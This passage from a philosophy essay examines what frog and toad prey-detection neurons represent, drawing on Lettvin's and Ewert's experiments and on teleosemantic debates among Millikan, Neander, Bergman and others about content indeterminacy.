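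Filimon glosses the place cell's signal as an English sentence, "I'm by the door", as if the rat were saying it. A neuroscientist who instead describes when the cell fires has, by Dennett's standard, only half of what she needs. She would also have to find out what the firing leads the rat to do, and she can't learn that from recordings of where the cell fires.

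## What a frog's or toad's prey signal reports

Frogs and toads find insects and worms mainly by sight, and experimenters have studied both what triggers a neural signal in these animals and what the animal does next. Philosophers have argued over the results for decades and still disagree about whether the signal behind a tongue strike means "fly", "frog food" or "small dark moving thing".

### Recordings from the frog's optic nerve

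A frog surrounded by motionless food will starve. Yet it will leap at almost any object the size of an insect or a worm, provided the object moves like one. Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, describe these habits before turning to what they recorded from the optic nerve. (Some later papers misdate the study to 1940, which is the number of its first page.)

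Earlier physiologists had mostly tested the frog's eye with small spots of light. Lettvin and his co-workers thought this could be misleading if the nerve fibres were sensitive to more complicated patterns. They compared the eye to a man who watches the sky and reports to a weather station in code. If his code has words only for kinds of cloud, nobody will learn it by flashing lights at him. So they showed their frogs various things, including discs, squares, dotted patterns and a photograph. Each frog lay still at the centre of a grey aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across, and the experimenters used magnets to slide objects over the hemisphere's inner surface. An electrode recorded from single fibres in the optic nerve, or from their endings in the tectum, the main visual area of a frog's brain.

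They found four kinds of fibre. One kind responded to sharp edges, another to moving edges and a third to dimming. The fourth kind, the "net convexity detectors", impressed them most. These fired when a dark object about 3° across or less entered the fibre's receptive field, the patch of the scene to which it was sensitive. (One degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length.) Neither changes in the general lighting nor the straight edge of a large object had any effect. When the experimenters moved a dark square 8° wide across a receptive field of about 7°, the fibre did not fire if an edge led, but it fired well if a corner led. The strongest responses came from objects about half as wide as the field, and jerky movement worked better than smooth movement.

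The response also depended on whether the object moved relative to its background. A convexity detector did not respond when the experimenters waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's point of view, in front of the eye. It responded strongly when they slid a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together.

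Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers", and asked, "Could one better describe a system for detecting an accessible bug?" One probably could, if the description has to be exact, because the fibre also responded to the object on the photograph, which was the size of a fly but wasn't a bug. "Small dark moving thing" isn't quite right either, because a convexity detector keeps firing after the object stops inside its field, and a tenth of a second of darkness permanently stops the firing even though the object is still there when the light returns. A closer English rendering would be "Something with a curved edge, darker than what is behind it, has moved in here and has not been out of sight since."

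These recordings show only what makes the fibres fire, because the frogs were lying still and had no chance to strike. Philosophers are interested in the signal that comes between seeing the prey and shooting out the tongue, and a fibre in the optic nerve is only one of its sources. Otto-Joachim Grüsser later showed that no single type of output cell in the retina of frogs or toads is specific to prey.

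### Cardboard worms

Jörg-Peter Ewert, a German neurobiologist, studied the next stage in toads. He moved black cardboard rectangles past a toad at a constant speed and counted how often it tried to catch them in 30 seconds. The smallest was a square 2.5 mm wide. The toad tried to catch the rectangle more often as he lengthened it in its direction of travel, like a crawling worm, up to a limit. It lost interest when he lengthened the rectangle across its direction of travel, like an upright post. Toads avoided large compact objects.

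This result is a problem for describing the toad's prey signal as "small dark moving thing". A bar 2.5 mm by 20 mm is equally small, dark and mobile whether it travels upright or lengthwise, but the toad tries to catch it only when it travels lengthwise. A description of what the toad's visual system picks out therefore has to mention the object's shape in relation to its movement. Collier (2018), in *Seeing Past Causes*, calls this combination of features "wormy".

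Cells in the toad's retina do not distinguish between the two orientations. They respond to a bar that is tall across its path in much the same way as to a square of the same height. But one class of cells in the tectum, which Ewert called T5.2, does respond differently to the two orientations. According to Collier, some retinal cells excite a T5.2 cell through other tectal cells, while an overlapping set inhibits it through the pretectum, a neighbouring region whose cells are sensitive to height across the path. A worm-like object produces a lot of excitation and little inhibition, while an upright bar produces much more inhibition.

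Ewert's group also recorded from T5.2 cells in freely moving toads. When the 2.5 mm by 20 mm bar moved lengthwise through a cell's receptive field, the cell fired a strong burst just before the toad turned towards the bar. When the bar moved upright, the cell hardly fired and the toad did not turn. The experimenters then used a second electrode to destroy part of the pretectum on the same side of the brain, and showed the toad the upright bar again. The same cell now fired strongly, and the toad turned to catch the bar.

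The lesion is better evidence than the recordings alone, because it changed the cell's response and the toad's behaviour in the same direction. It doesn't show that T5.2 cells alone cause the turn. Pretectal lesions also make other tectal cells more responsive and leave toads unable to judge distance, so several changes could have contributed. Ewert thinks that combinations of cell types select each movement. The response of T5.2 cells also depends on the toad's condition, and is very weak in toads that have just eaten their fill and in hungry toads during the mating season, even though the object is the same.

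None of the cardboard was food, so if T5.2 firing means "prey", every burst in these experiments was a mistake, both before and after the lesion. If it means "wormy thing", the bursts before the lesion were correct and only the burst at the upright bar was a mistake. The recordings are consistent with both readings, so choosing between them requires a theory of what gives a signal its content.

### Why selection admits all three candidates

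Philosophers have mostly applied teleosemantic theories to frogs and toads. These theories explain content in terms of functions, and functions in terms of natural selection. On this account, a trait's function is whatever earlier traits of the same type did that led selection to favour them. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is a function, because the noise did nothing for our ancestors. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, and in the same way a theory based on functions can allow for signals that are wrong.

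Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, sets out a basic version of the theory. If earlier signals of a certain type helped frogs survive when some condition held, and this helps explain why frogs still have such signals, then the signal is supposed to occur only when that condition holds. The condition counts as the signal's content only if every other signal in the same family has a different condition. A frog has one signal for prey straight ahead and others for prey to the left or right, so the prey's location can be part of the content. The presence of oxygen can't be, because all these signals depend on it equally.

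All three English candidates pass this test for the frog.

1. Ancestral frogs produced the signal when a fly was in a certain place, struck there, and ate the fly. This helps explain why frogs still have the signal, so the signal is supposed to occur only when there is a fly in that place.
2. The frogs found flies by responding to small dark moving things. That is also part of the explanation, so the signal is supposed to occur only when there is a small dark moving thing in that place.
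3. The flies did the frogs good only because they were food. So the signal is supposed to occur only when there is frog food in that place.

The theory does exclude some contents. A frog will snap at an air-gun pellet, but catching pellets never helped a frog survive, so the signal doesn't mean "pellet". However, the theory has no way to choose among conditions that were all present when a strike succeeded and that all help explain the success. Bergman credits Karen Neander with the point that these candidates form a series, in which the frog tracks small dark moving things in order to track flies, and flies in order to track food. Philosophers call the candidates near the senses "low" and those near the benefit "high".

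The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this into a general objection. As Usher (2004) reports it in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, evolution depends on how many flies a frog eats, not on how we describe them. If nearly all the small dark moving things in a frog's pond are flies, the same history fits both "fly" and "small dark moving thing". One answer is that history includes causes as well as events. When two properties occur together, selection favours a response because of the property that helped the animal survive. But Usher notes that this answer doesn't favour "fly", because flies kept the frogs alive by being nourishing. Being a fly was as incidental to the frogs' survival as being small and dark.

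### A hundred tongue strikes

An invented example shows how much the number of mistakes differs between the candidates. Suppose a frog strikes 100 times, 99 times at small dark moving things and once at nothing. Of the 99 things, 80 are edible insects (70 flies and 10 beetles) and 19 are pellets or scraps of leaf. The frog never strikes at an inedible fly, and each edible insect provides one unit of food.

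| Reading of the signal | Correct signals | Errors | Food per correct signal | Food from errors | Total food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small dark moving thing | 99 | 1 | 0.81 | 0 | 80 |
| Frog food | 80 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 80 |
| Fly | 70 | 30 | 1 | 10 | 80 |

On the lowest reading the frog is almost always right, but correct signals are less valuable because 19 of the 99 lead to nothing edible. If the signal means "frog food", the frog is wrong 20 times, but every correct signal leads to a meal. "Fly" does worse than "frog food" in this example because it adds ten errors without making correct signals more valuable, and those ten errors feed the frog as well as any correct signal does. This result depends on the numbers, since correct signals would be more valuable under "fly" if flies were twice as nourishing as beetles. Still, the example suggests that "fly", the candidate most people think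 of first, is also the hardest to defend.

The total amount of food is the same in every row, and Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, shows why it has to be. He imagines a creature called Democritus with a detector that goes on whenever something orange and round is near. Most of the orange round things around him are peaches, which are good for him. Martínez defines the detector's contribution to fitness as an indicator of some property F:

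FC(F) = P(F) × [P(on|F) × w(on|F) + P(off|F) × w(off|F)] + P(not F) × [P(on|not F) × w(on|not F) + P(off|not F) × w(off|not F)]

Here P stands for probability and w for average effect on fitness, so P(on|F) is the chance that the detector goes on when F is present, and w(on|F) is what Democritus gains on average when it does. The formula divides all occasions into hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, and averages the gain over them. If we change F from "peach" to "orange round thing", some false alarms become hits, but the occasions and their results are the same, so the average doesn't change. A theory based only on how much a detector contributed to fitness as an indicator of F therefore gives no reason to choose "peach" over "orange round thing", or the reverse.

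On Martínez's analysis, assigning a signal low content maximises its reliability, meaning the chance that it is true when it occurs, while assigning it high content maximises the benefit of a true signal. In the invented example, moving from "small dark moving thing" to "frog food" lowers reliability from 99 per cent to 80 per cent and raises the value of a true signal from 0.81 to 1. Ancestral frogs needed some of each, because a signal would have been useless if it never led to food, however reliable it was, or if it was hardly ever true.

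### What the consumer needs

Ruth Millikan bases a signal's content on how the signal benefits whatever uses it. In her view, a representation guides a consumer, which is the mechanism that uses the signal to do its own job. The consumer can be another animal, as when a beaver slaps its tail on the water and nearby beavers dive for cover. Inside a frog, the consumer might be the mechanism that moves the tongue, or even the digestive system. To find the content, Millikan looks at past occasions when the consumer did its job and asks what the world had to be like for the signal to have helped. The frog's digestive system did its job when there was food where the frog snapped, whether or not the food was dark, so for Millikan the signal means "frog food".

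This deals with what Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, calls "horizontal" indeterminacy, which concerns which link in the causal chain a signal reports, such as an insect or the light it reflects. "Vertical" indeterminacy concerns which property of a single link it reports, such as an insect's being small or its being nutritious. His example is a set of neurons in dragonflies that are silent until a small target, about 1° to 2° across, moves in a particular direction. When they fire, the dragonfly changes course, and it catches its prey about 95 per cent of the time. To apply Millikan's theory, we take it as given that the neurons have fired and ask what else explains a successful catch. The explanation still includes the mosquito in front of the dragonfly, but not the pattern of light on the dragonfly's eye, which mattered only because it made the neurons fire.

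The vertical problem remains. For a past strike to have done a frog good, the insect had to be nutritious and free of poison and infection, and no crow could be close enough to eat the frog. If the signal's content includes all these conditions, it is something like "uninfected, non-poisonous food with no crow nearby". Neander made the same objection using the male hoverfly, which chases females. Ancestral males reproduced by catching females that were fertile and lived long enough to lay eggs. If the content of the male's signal includes both conditions, he makes a perceptual mistake whenever he chases a female that a bat is about to eat.

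To trim these contents, Millikan excludes conditions like gravity, which are only the background to a success, and looks for the least detailed explanation that still accounts for the success. But Artiga points out that being nutritious and being small enough to swallow are specific features of the prey that helped to cause the success, not just background. Millikan has also said that a signal's content must be something its producer can detect. Bergman cites Martínez's answer that producers can generally detect these very specific conditions too, in the theory's sense of "detect". This could easily be true if detecting a condition only means being more likely to signal when the condition holds. A healthy fly with no crow beside it makes the frog's signal more likely, just as any other fly does.

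The philosopher Paul Pietroski raises a different worry in a story recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The kimu are imaginary animals that cannot see colour, until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things produce. These kimu enjoy the sight of red and climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise. Selection favours the mutation only because the climb happens to keep them away from snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means "no snorf here" and not "red". But if someone planted a red flag among a group of snorf, these kimu would walk towards it.

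Millikan accepts this result. She replies that a signal doesn't have to represent the properties that cause it. Otherwise, she argues, a tortoise could never think that there was something to eat in a certain direction, because nobody can see nutrition. That is a fair reply for the tortoise, which finds out whether the thing was food by eating it. It is less convincing for the kimu, which may never have met a snorf. Frogs are more like the tortoise, but the English word "food" is still about as far from what a frog can see as "snorf" is from what a kimu can see. Using "food" as a gloss describes why the signal is useful, not how the frog recognises its prey.

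### What the detector responds to

Neander chooses reliability. On her theory, a simple perceptual signal represents whatever feature it has the function of responding to, so the frog's signal means roughly "small dark moving thing". When a frog snaps at a pellet, its eyes and brain are doing what they were selected to do, and Neander finds it strange to say that a system that is working properly is misrepresenting the world. She accepts that healthy people often make mistakes, but people learn and draw inferences, and a good method of inference can still lead to a false conclusion. A frog's response to small moving things is presumably innate rather than learned or inferred.

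The signal can still be wrong. If an experimenter makes a toad's T5.2 cell fire by passing a current through it, the cell is responding to something it isn't supposed to respond to. The same is true when the cell fires in response to the upright bar after the pretectal lesion.

By 2017 Neander was also arguing from the practice of vision science. According to Collier, she holds that we should assign contents that help to explain how a visual circuit processes what reaches the eye. For the toad, "wormy" does this better than "prey". A red earthworm, *Eisenia foetida*, tastes unpleasant to toads and Collier doesn't count it as toad prey, but it makes T5.2 cells fire because it has the right shape and movement. Neander also points out that, in standard theories of vision, a brain has to represent an object's visible surfaces before it can represent any of its invisible properties, such as whether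 it is good to eat. On Millikan's theory, the frog would represent only the invisible property.

The main objection to Neander is that the frog's signal is a more reliable guide to a certain pattern of light on the retina, and to the activity of the retinal cells that receive it, than to a small dark moving thing. If reliability determines what the signal means, then the signal should mean something about the frog's own retina. Hardly anyone accepts that, because a frog strikes at things in front of it. Neander has proposed ways to avoid this conclusion, and several philosophers have argued that they fail.

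Usher's rival theory doesn't use selected functions, but it meets the same difficulty. He suggests that a cell represents the thing with which its firing shares the most mutual information, a statistical measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Mistakes are then a normal result of noisy processing, not a malfunction, which fits the frog's case. But if an insect affects the cell only through the retina, the cell's firing can't carry more information about the insect than about the retina's activity. Usher compares only the kinds of item that a network can categorise, and his theory needs some such restriction to exclude retinal patterns from what the cell could represent.

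Ewert's recordings partly support Neander. In toads that could move freely, tectal cells responded to the real size of an object, while retinal cells responded to the size of its image. A small object nearby and a large one further away can produce the same image, so a tectal cell that responds differently to them is not tracking image size. "Wormy thing out there" therefore describes its firing better than "wormy patch on the retina". The evidence is not decisive, because the toad probably judges distance from how the image shifts as it moves, and someone could say that the cell represents this longer sequence of retinal events.

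Fred Dretske suggested in 1986 that an animal can represent a distant object, and not just the stimuli that come from it, only if it can go on learning new ways to detect that object. Toads do learn new signs of food. A toad that is repeatedly fed mealworms by hand starts to treat large moving objects, such as the hand, as prey. That would make "food" a more attractive translation of a trained toad's signal, since food is what the worm and the hand have in common. "Wormy", which fits an untrained toad well, no longer covers everything the trained toad tries to catch. But Dretske's condition is hard to apply strictly. As Barry Loewer objected, learning stops when the animal dies, so the animal uses only a finite list of signs over its life, and the signal could still represent that list.

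### What the tongue does on its own

David Papineau, who developed his theory at the same time as Millikan, began with human desires. A desire represents the result it has the biological purpose of producing, and a belief represents whatever has to be true for actions based on it to satisfy the desire. If I want food and my belief sends me to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge. Like Millikan's theory, Papineau's theory ties content to benefit, so it has trouble with contents that include every condition for a benefit.

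In 2016 Papineau proposed limiting a signal's content to what must be true for its consumer to do its own part, leaving aside what the consumer does only with the help of other parts of the body. Feeding the frog takes a stomach as well as a tongue, but the strike mechanism's own part is catching the insect, which requires a flying insect within reach. Papineau's content is therefore close to "fly", though wider, since it also covers mosquitoes. It leaves out the crow, because keeping clear of crows is not part of the tongue's job.

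Bergman doubts that the limit holds, and asks why the tongue's own job is to catch flying insects rather than, say, non-poisonous flying insects. Poisonous insects do the frog no good, and nothing else in the frog has the job of making sure its catch is safe. If a separate mechanism in the mouth spat out poisonous insects, Papineau could assign that job to it. Without one, the tongue's job seems to include safety, and then there is no obvious place to stop adding conditions. A supporter might reply that physiologists already know what tongues do and simply describe it as "catching insects". But that reply relies on the physiologists' English description, and the theory was supposed to tell us whether that description was right.

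### Building one content from several

Martínez proposes to construct the signal's content out of all the candidates, and thinks these theories are mistaken in trying to pick one and discard the rest. The properties that Democritus's ancestors relied on occur together for a reason. Peaches are round, orange and nourishing because of the way peach trees grow. Philosophers call a group of properties that some underlying process keeps together a "homeostatic property cluster". Martínez derives a single cluster from the properties that mattered while the detector was spreading through the population, and this cluster gives the signal its content. In the frog's case, smallness, darkness, movement and food value would together pick out the kind of animal that has them all.

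This proposal is attractive partly because the frog no longer has to represent just a dot or just a nutrient. It also explains why "fly" seems natural, since "fly" names a kind of thing and the other candidates name properties. But English may not have a word that fits the cluster exactly. Frogs eat many sorts of insect, and neither "fly" nor "insect" has the boundaries that a frog's feeding history would give it.

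Artiga regards the proposals of Millikan and Martínez as the two most promising. He thinks Millikan's producers and consumers solve the horizontal problem and that Martínez has reduced the vertical one, although he sees serious drawbacks in Martínez's framework. His own "explanation-based teleosemantics" combines what he considers the best features of both. He wants it to give a signal a single content that is close to what scientists and ordinary people would say it means. He therefore rejects the idea that the dragonfly represents all the candidate properties together. "Small, black, nutritious, non-poisonous, fitness-enhancing mosquito" would be a single content, but no biologist would recognise it.

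Artiga's second requirement is hard to apply because the people who have thought most about the frog disagree about what the right answer would be. Neander would reject "frog food" even if Millikan could exclude crows and infections from the signal's content, and Millikan would reject "small dark moving thing" even if Neander could exclude the retinal image. Bergman takes this disagreement as a reason to accept all the candidates and treat the content as really indeterminate. Collier connects the disagreement to what each side wants to explain. "Wormy" explains how the toad's visual circuit sorts one moving object from another, and "prey" explains why it is appropriate for a toad to strike when the circuit responds. "Prey" doesn't help a physiologist predict which cardboard shapes will activate a T5.2 cell, and "wormy" does little to help an ecologist explain why toads have such cells at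 all.

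## Signals with several contents, or with none of their own

Bergman suggests that the frog's signal means "fly", "frog food" and "small dark moving thing" all at once, a view he calls indeterminacy realism. Most philosophers who argue about the frog think a theory has failed if it leaves several candidate meanings. Bergman thinks such a theory may be describing the frog correctly, and that it is a mistake to insist on a single meaning.

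### No agreed answer to check a theory against

To test a theory of content, we need cases where we already know the content. Many human beliefs qualify, since everyone agrees that the belief that it is raining is about rain. Bergman, developing a short argument of Papineau's, points out that the frog is not such a case, because Neander and Millikan disagree even about which content a good theory should assign.

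More general ideas about what content is for don't settle the question either, because they support different answers. One is that content should make sense of what an animal does, which favours more and more demanding contents, since a strike makes even more sense if the fly isn't poisonous. Another is that content should reflect what the animal can tell apart, which favours "small dark moving thing". Anyone who wants a single answer has to decide how much weight to give each idea, and the two sides disagree about that.

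Disagreement alone is weak evidence that a question has no single answer. Geologists argued for decades about whether continents move, and one side was right. But they disagreed about what had happened to the continents, whereas Neander and Millikan could agree about everything that happened to the frog's ancestors. Both can accept that the signal is supposed to occur when there is a small dark moving thing, and also when there is food. They disagree only about which of these norms should be called the content. Bergman therefore thinks a realist can accept all the norms, and everything each explains, without choosing one as the content.

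He also argues that the candidate meanings are limited. Kripke imagined a sceptic who asks whether someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 means "plus" or "quus". Quus gives the same answers as plus for small numbers and 5 for everything else. If past use alone fixes meaning, no future use is ever wrong, so the word means nothing. The frog's signal isn't open-ended in this way, because nobody thinks it means "pellet" or "distant helicopter".

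This limit depends on the assumption that natural ways of resembling the past can be distinguished from artificial ones. Bergman acknowledges in his later paper that every successful strike so far also fits the pattern "an insect before a certain date, or a pellet after it". He uses the distinction to exclude such patterns, and says philosophers need it for many other purposes too. He also hasn't decided what to do about "a certain image on the frog's retina", a candidate that his basic theory admits and almost everyone else rejects.

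### The indeterminacy profile

Bergman (2024) calls the set of contents that a theory assigns to a signal the signal's "indeterminacy profile". A theory assigns a content to a signal when the signal meets the theory's condition for having that content, so a signal that meets several of these conditions has several contents.

A bounded profile of contents can still be a bad one. Bergman imagines a crude theory on which a thought means any fact that helped to cause it. In his example, he is visiting his parents for Christmas and thinks that his mother is tall. Her height helped to cause the thought, but so did the visit, which prompted him to think about her height. The theory therefore gives his thought two contents, one about his mother and one about his travels. This makes the theory hopeless, even though it doesn't add a content about the first man on the moon.

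Bergman therefore proposes two tests, which he would also apply to a theory that assigned only one content to each signal. Theoretical adequacy requires contents to do what we want of them, which is to allow for error, make sense of behaviour and fit the information the signal carries. Extensional adequacy requires the theory to account for the contents that people actually attribute.

He thinks the frog's profile does well on the first test. When the frog strikes at a pellet, its signal is correct that a small dark moving thing is present but wrong that food is. The signal can therefore be more or less correct, and correct in some respects but not others, and the candidate contents form what Bergman calls a mosaic. Martínez's two measures fit this mosaic, because "small dark moving thing" best predicts when the signal occurs and "food" best explains why striking is worthwhile.

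An obvious objection is that truth seems to be all or nothing. Bergman replies that being correct may not be the same as being true, since some philosophers think that only language-like representations can be true or false. But if the signal can only be correct in some respect, while an English sentence can be plainly true, then the two differ in a way that rewording the translation can't remove.

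Bergman first defended his view by comparing the signal to a vague word like "bald", which people use successfully even though it is plainly wrong for a man with a full head of hair. In 2024 he concluded that the frog's signal is probably not vague in this way. If we treat "My mother is tall" as having a set of precise contents, such as "at least 179.9 cm", "at least 180.0 cm" and "at least 180.1 cm", the set must start and stop somewhere, but "tall" doesn't seem to have a sharp boundary there either. Adding a second layer, with several profiles instead of one, doesn't help, because a sentence that meets the conditions for having contents P and Q, and also for having Q and R, simply has P, Q and R.

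Bergman prefers Millikan's account, which ties "tall" to an extreme, something like being as tall as a person can be. On this account, the word applies when someone's height is close enough to that extreme for the word to be useful. "Close enough" is vague, so for any exact height it can be unsettled whether that height is the cutoff for "tall". But the frog's signal definitely has each of its contents, so a vague English word wouldn't translate it well, even if the word's borderline cases were small dark things of doubtful food value.

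### One sentence for three contents

If Bergman is right, none of the three familiar translations is exact. Suppose the signal's profile contains only "small dark moving thing", "fly" and "frog food". The table shows which of these contents are correct when the frog strikes at various things, and whether a sentence joining them with "or" or "and" would be true.

| Target of the strike | Small dark moving thing | Fly | Frog food | Joined with "or" | Joined with "and" |
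|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edible fly | correct | correct | correct | true | true |
| Edible beetle | correct | wrong | correct | true | false |
| Pellet | correct | wrong | wrong | true | false |
| Nothing | wrong | wrong | wrong | false | false |

The "or" sentence treats the beetle and the pellet alike, although the signal is accurate about the beetle in two respects and about the pellet in only one. The "and" sentence treats a strike at a beetle as no better than a strike at nothing. Joining the candidates in one sentence produces a single new content, which the signal doesn't have.

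Hacohen and Vishne, in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, use the difference between "X or Y" and "X" to argue against views like Bergman's. They claim that representing one thing rules out representing another, much as being legally married to one person rules out being legally married to another. Someone can have two legal spouses only if two countries recognise different marriages. Similarly, they argue, a brain state can have two contents only relative to two different things, such as two evolved functions. Both functions occur together in nature, and only a researcher considers one without the other, so the contents depend partly on the researcher.

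Their main example is an experiment by Valerio Mante and colleagues (2013), in which two macaques watched flashing dots. Some of the dots drifted left or right together, and some were red and others green. A cue told the monkey whether to judge the movement or the colour. Most of the neurons that the experimenters recorded in the prefrontal cortex responded to a mixture of features, but the population as a whole kept movement and colour apart. Hacohen and Vishne explain how this is possible with two imaginary neurons whose firing depends on two features, X and Y:

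n₁ = ½X + ½Y

n₂ = ½X − ½Y

If X is 6 and Y is 2, the neurons fire at 4 and 2. Neither rate alone is enough to work out X or Y, but their sum gives X and their difference gives Y. The pair therefore tracks both features at once.

The monkeys are a good example of one population tracking two things, but the argument about marriage is less convincing. A driver can obey the speed limit while breaking the seat belt law, and both laws apply even if nobody considers them one at a time. If content is a norm that applies to a signal, as Bergman thinks, then several norms can apply to one signal in the same way. Hacohen and Vishne need a reason to think that representing is more like being married than like being subject to a law.

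The monkeys' brain states are also easier to put into English than the frog's signal. Movement and colour vary independently, so "The dots are drifting left" and "The dots are mostly red" could express the two contents separately. Two sentences would be better than one joined by "and", because the population can represent the movement correctly and the colour incorrectly.

### A sentence made to match

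Bergman imagines an English sentence, S, that is indeterminate in exactly the way the frog's signal is. It would be unsettled whether S meant that there was a fly over there, a small dark moving thing over there, and so on. S would not be very good for communication, but a talking frog that heard it could still decide what to do. Bergman uses S only to show that such a representation can be useful. But if S is possible, an English sentence could have exactly the signal's contents, which raises the question of how English could get such a sentence.

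The quickest way to get an English expression with the same contents as the frog's signal would be to stipulate that "Zop there" has those contents. But this might only introduce "zop" as a name for them, as "Euclid's first proposition" names a piece of geometry. People can use that name without knowing any geometry, and the name by itself is neither true nor false. If "zop" is only a name, "The frog's signal means *zop*" describes the frog but doesn't report anything in the pond.

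If people instead point at the pond and say "Zop there", the sentence reports something in the pond. It is right about food if there is food there, and right about small dark moving things if there is one there. For each candidate content, then, the sentence has the same satisfaction conditions as the signal, and the speaker doesn't have to know what they are. Similarly, someone who repeats a Hungarian sentence on a friend's instructions can say something true without understanding it. But the sentence and the signal don't match by a Fregean standard, because the speaker thinks of the contents as "whatever the frog's signal means", and the frog presumably doesn't think about its signal at all.

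"Zop" would also be hard to keep indeterminate. Bergman argues that the more a representation takes part in inference, the fewer contents it has. Building on Dretske's point about learning, he imagines a frog that learns to ignore small dark things after the pop of an air gun. If its signal means "small dark moving thing", the frog now fails to signal when the signal would be correct, even though it has become better at finding food. It therefore seems more natural to say that the signal was about flies or food all along. Similarly, if an animal can use one representation for many purposes, the needs of any single action can't fix the content, so the content is whatever has to be true for all those uses to succeed.

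Bergman applies this argument to beliefs, not to sentences, and admits that it isn't conclusive, since learning might change what the signal means. But something similar would probably happen to "zop". Suppose people start inferring "Zop there" from a buzzing noise, and use it to decide where to hang flypaper as well as where to put a hungry frog. Sooner or later somebody will ask whether a beetle counts. If they settle the question, "zop" will have lost one of its contents. They could avoid this by saying "zop as far as food goes" and "zop as far as flies go", but then they might as well list the contents in ordinary English. Or they could use the word only as a cry on seeing something small, dark and moving, with striking as the only proper response. "Zop" would then still match the signal, but it would be much more like a beaver's tail slap than like an English word.

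### Quine's translators and Davidson's thermometers

Quine argued that even human languages have no uniquely correct translation. He imagined a linguist studying an unfamiliar language with only the speakers' behaviour and surroundings as evidence. When a rabbit runs past, someone says "Gavagai". The linguist may translate this as "rabbit" or as "undetached part of a rabbit", provided that she adjusts her translations of other expressions to suit. According to *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), Quine compared the usual view of meaning to the myth of a museum, where meanings are the exhibits, words are their labels, and translation changes only the labels. He thought there were no such meanings for words to label. He concluded that nothing objective in the world can decide which translation is right, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and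 Radical Interpretation*.

If Quine is right, a French sentence has no exact English translation either, so lacking one is no special defect of a frog's signal. But his rival translations depend on adjustments elsewhere in the language. A linguist who translates a word as "part of a rabbit" instead of "rabbit" can also change how she translates the words for "the same" and "another", so that the whole scheme still fits what people say. The frog's prey signal belongs to a small family of signals for prey in different places, which leaves very little to adjust. So Bergman's reasons for thinking the signal has several contents have to come from its evolutionary history.

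Davidson accepted that different translations can do equally well, but in "What is Present to the Mind?" (1989) he denied that this makes the speaker's state of mind vague or unreal. He compared assigning meanings to assigning numbers in measurement. A day at 20°C is also a day at 68°F, and having two numbers for the temperature doesn't make the weather indeterminate. Some relations between the numbers depend only on the scale. For example, 20 is twice 10 in Celsius, but the same two temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. *Measuring the Mental* defends the comparison and argues against treating indeterminacy of meaning as another case where the evidence doesn't settle which theory is true.

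Bergman thinks this view differs from his own. Davidson holds that each good translation completely describes the same facts. Bergman argues that "fly" leaves out something about the signal that "food" includes, and that a complete description therefore has to mention both.

It is hard to say which view fits the frog better. Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures don't conflict, because a formula converts one into the other. But reading the frog's signal as "fly" does seem to conflict with reading it as "food" when the frog catches a beetle, because the frog has made a mistake only on the first reading. Davidson's supporter could reply that both readings give the same account of what the frog struck at and ate, and differ only in how they classify the beetle. That reply works if calling the strike a mistake is only a way of describing it, but not if a mistake is something that really happens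 to the frog.

### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan takes the bookkeeping view of error in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book. She holds that a brain state has content and accuracy conditions only relative to a gloss, an informal description that researchers choose for their own purposes. On her view, the same kind of state could have had a different content or none at all, and no special relation has to connect it with what it represents.

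Egan thinks neuroscience needs facts about the environment. Part of the early visual system takes in the intensity of light at each point and computes how quickly it changes from place to place. This usually picks out the edges of objects, because in our surroundings light tends to change sharply at an edge. For Egan, the full explanation includes the mathematical function, how neurons carry it out, and the reliable connection between sharp changes and edges. Saying that the neurons "represent an edge" adds nothing to that explanation, but it does connect the explanation to our original question of how people see where things are, and it lets us count some runs of the process as successes and others as mistakes.

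Egan applies this to the frog in a reply to a reader. A theorist who wants to know about the frog's place in its environment may interpret the signal as "fly". Someone who asks how the process helps the frog survive may prefer "food", and someone studying how the prey-catching mechanism works may choose "small dark moving thing". On this view, the signal has no content until someone provides a gloss, so it makes little sense to ask whether an English sentence has exactly the signal's content. We can ask only whether the gloss suits its purpose.

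The reader objected that calling something a "prey-catching mechanism" is already an interpretation, so there is no neutral theory for the gloss to cover. Egan agreed that researchers start with a capacity they describe in terms of meaning, but denied that their explanation must use those terms too. Her reply seems right, though limited. People can start by asking why opium "wants" to send them to sleep and reach an explanation that mentions only molecules.

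In *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, Orlandi (2026) is not convinced that the indeterminacy of such signals supports Egan. Orlandi argues that even if we can't say exactly what a toad's neurons represent, it doesn't follow that they represent nothing, or that only our interests determine what they represent. How the mechanism works and where the toad lives make some contents much more plausible than others. Egan also points out that the same state could have had another meaning in another system. Orlandi replies that the same kind of barometer can work as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on what it measures and in what context. Likewise, a state could have a genuine meaning in the toad that it would not have had elsewhere.

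Egan also uses the comparison with temperature to argue that describing a belief with an English sentence doesn't make the belief sentence-like, any more than describing the weather as 20°C makes the weather a number. Orlandi accepts this point. But choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit is more arbitrary than choosing which belief to attribute to someone. If we say that a person believes it is raining, we are picking out a state that leads them to take an umbrella, not to laugh uncontrollably, and a realist will want to know why that description works.

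Bergman borrows part of Egan's view to explain why, if the frog's signal has several contents, nearly every scientist and philosopher attributes only one. He suggests that people name a single content as a convenient way of pointing to the whole profile of contents, and choose whichever one suits what they are explaining. Unlike Egan, he thinks the signal had that profile before they chose. This explains the disagreement about the frog well, but Egan can explain it just as well without the profile.

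### What a face cell represents

Egan's view combines realism about vehicles with pragmatism about content. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call these "uneasy bedfellows". The combination would certainly be uneasy if neuroscientists could not tell some vehicles apart without mentioning what they represent. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, argues that they cannot do so for cells that respond to faces.

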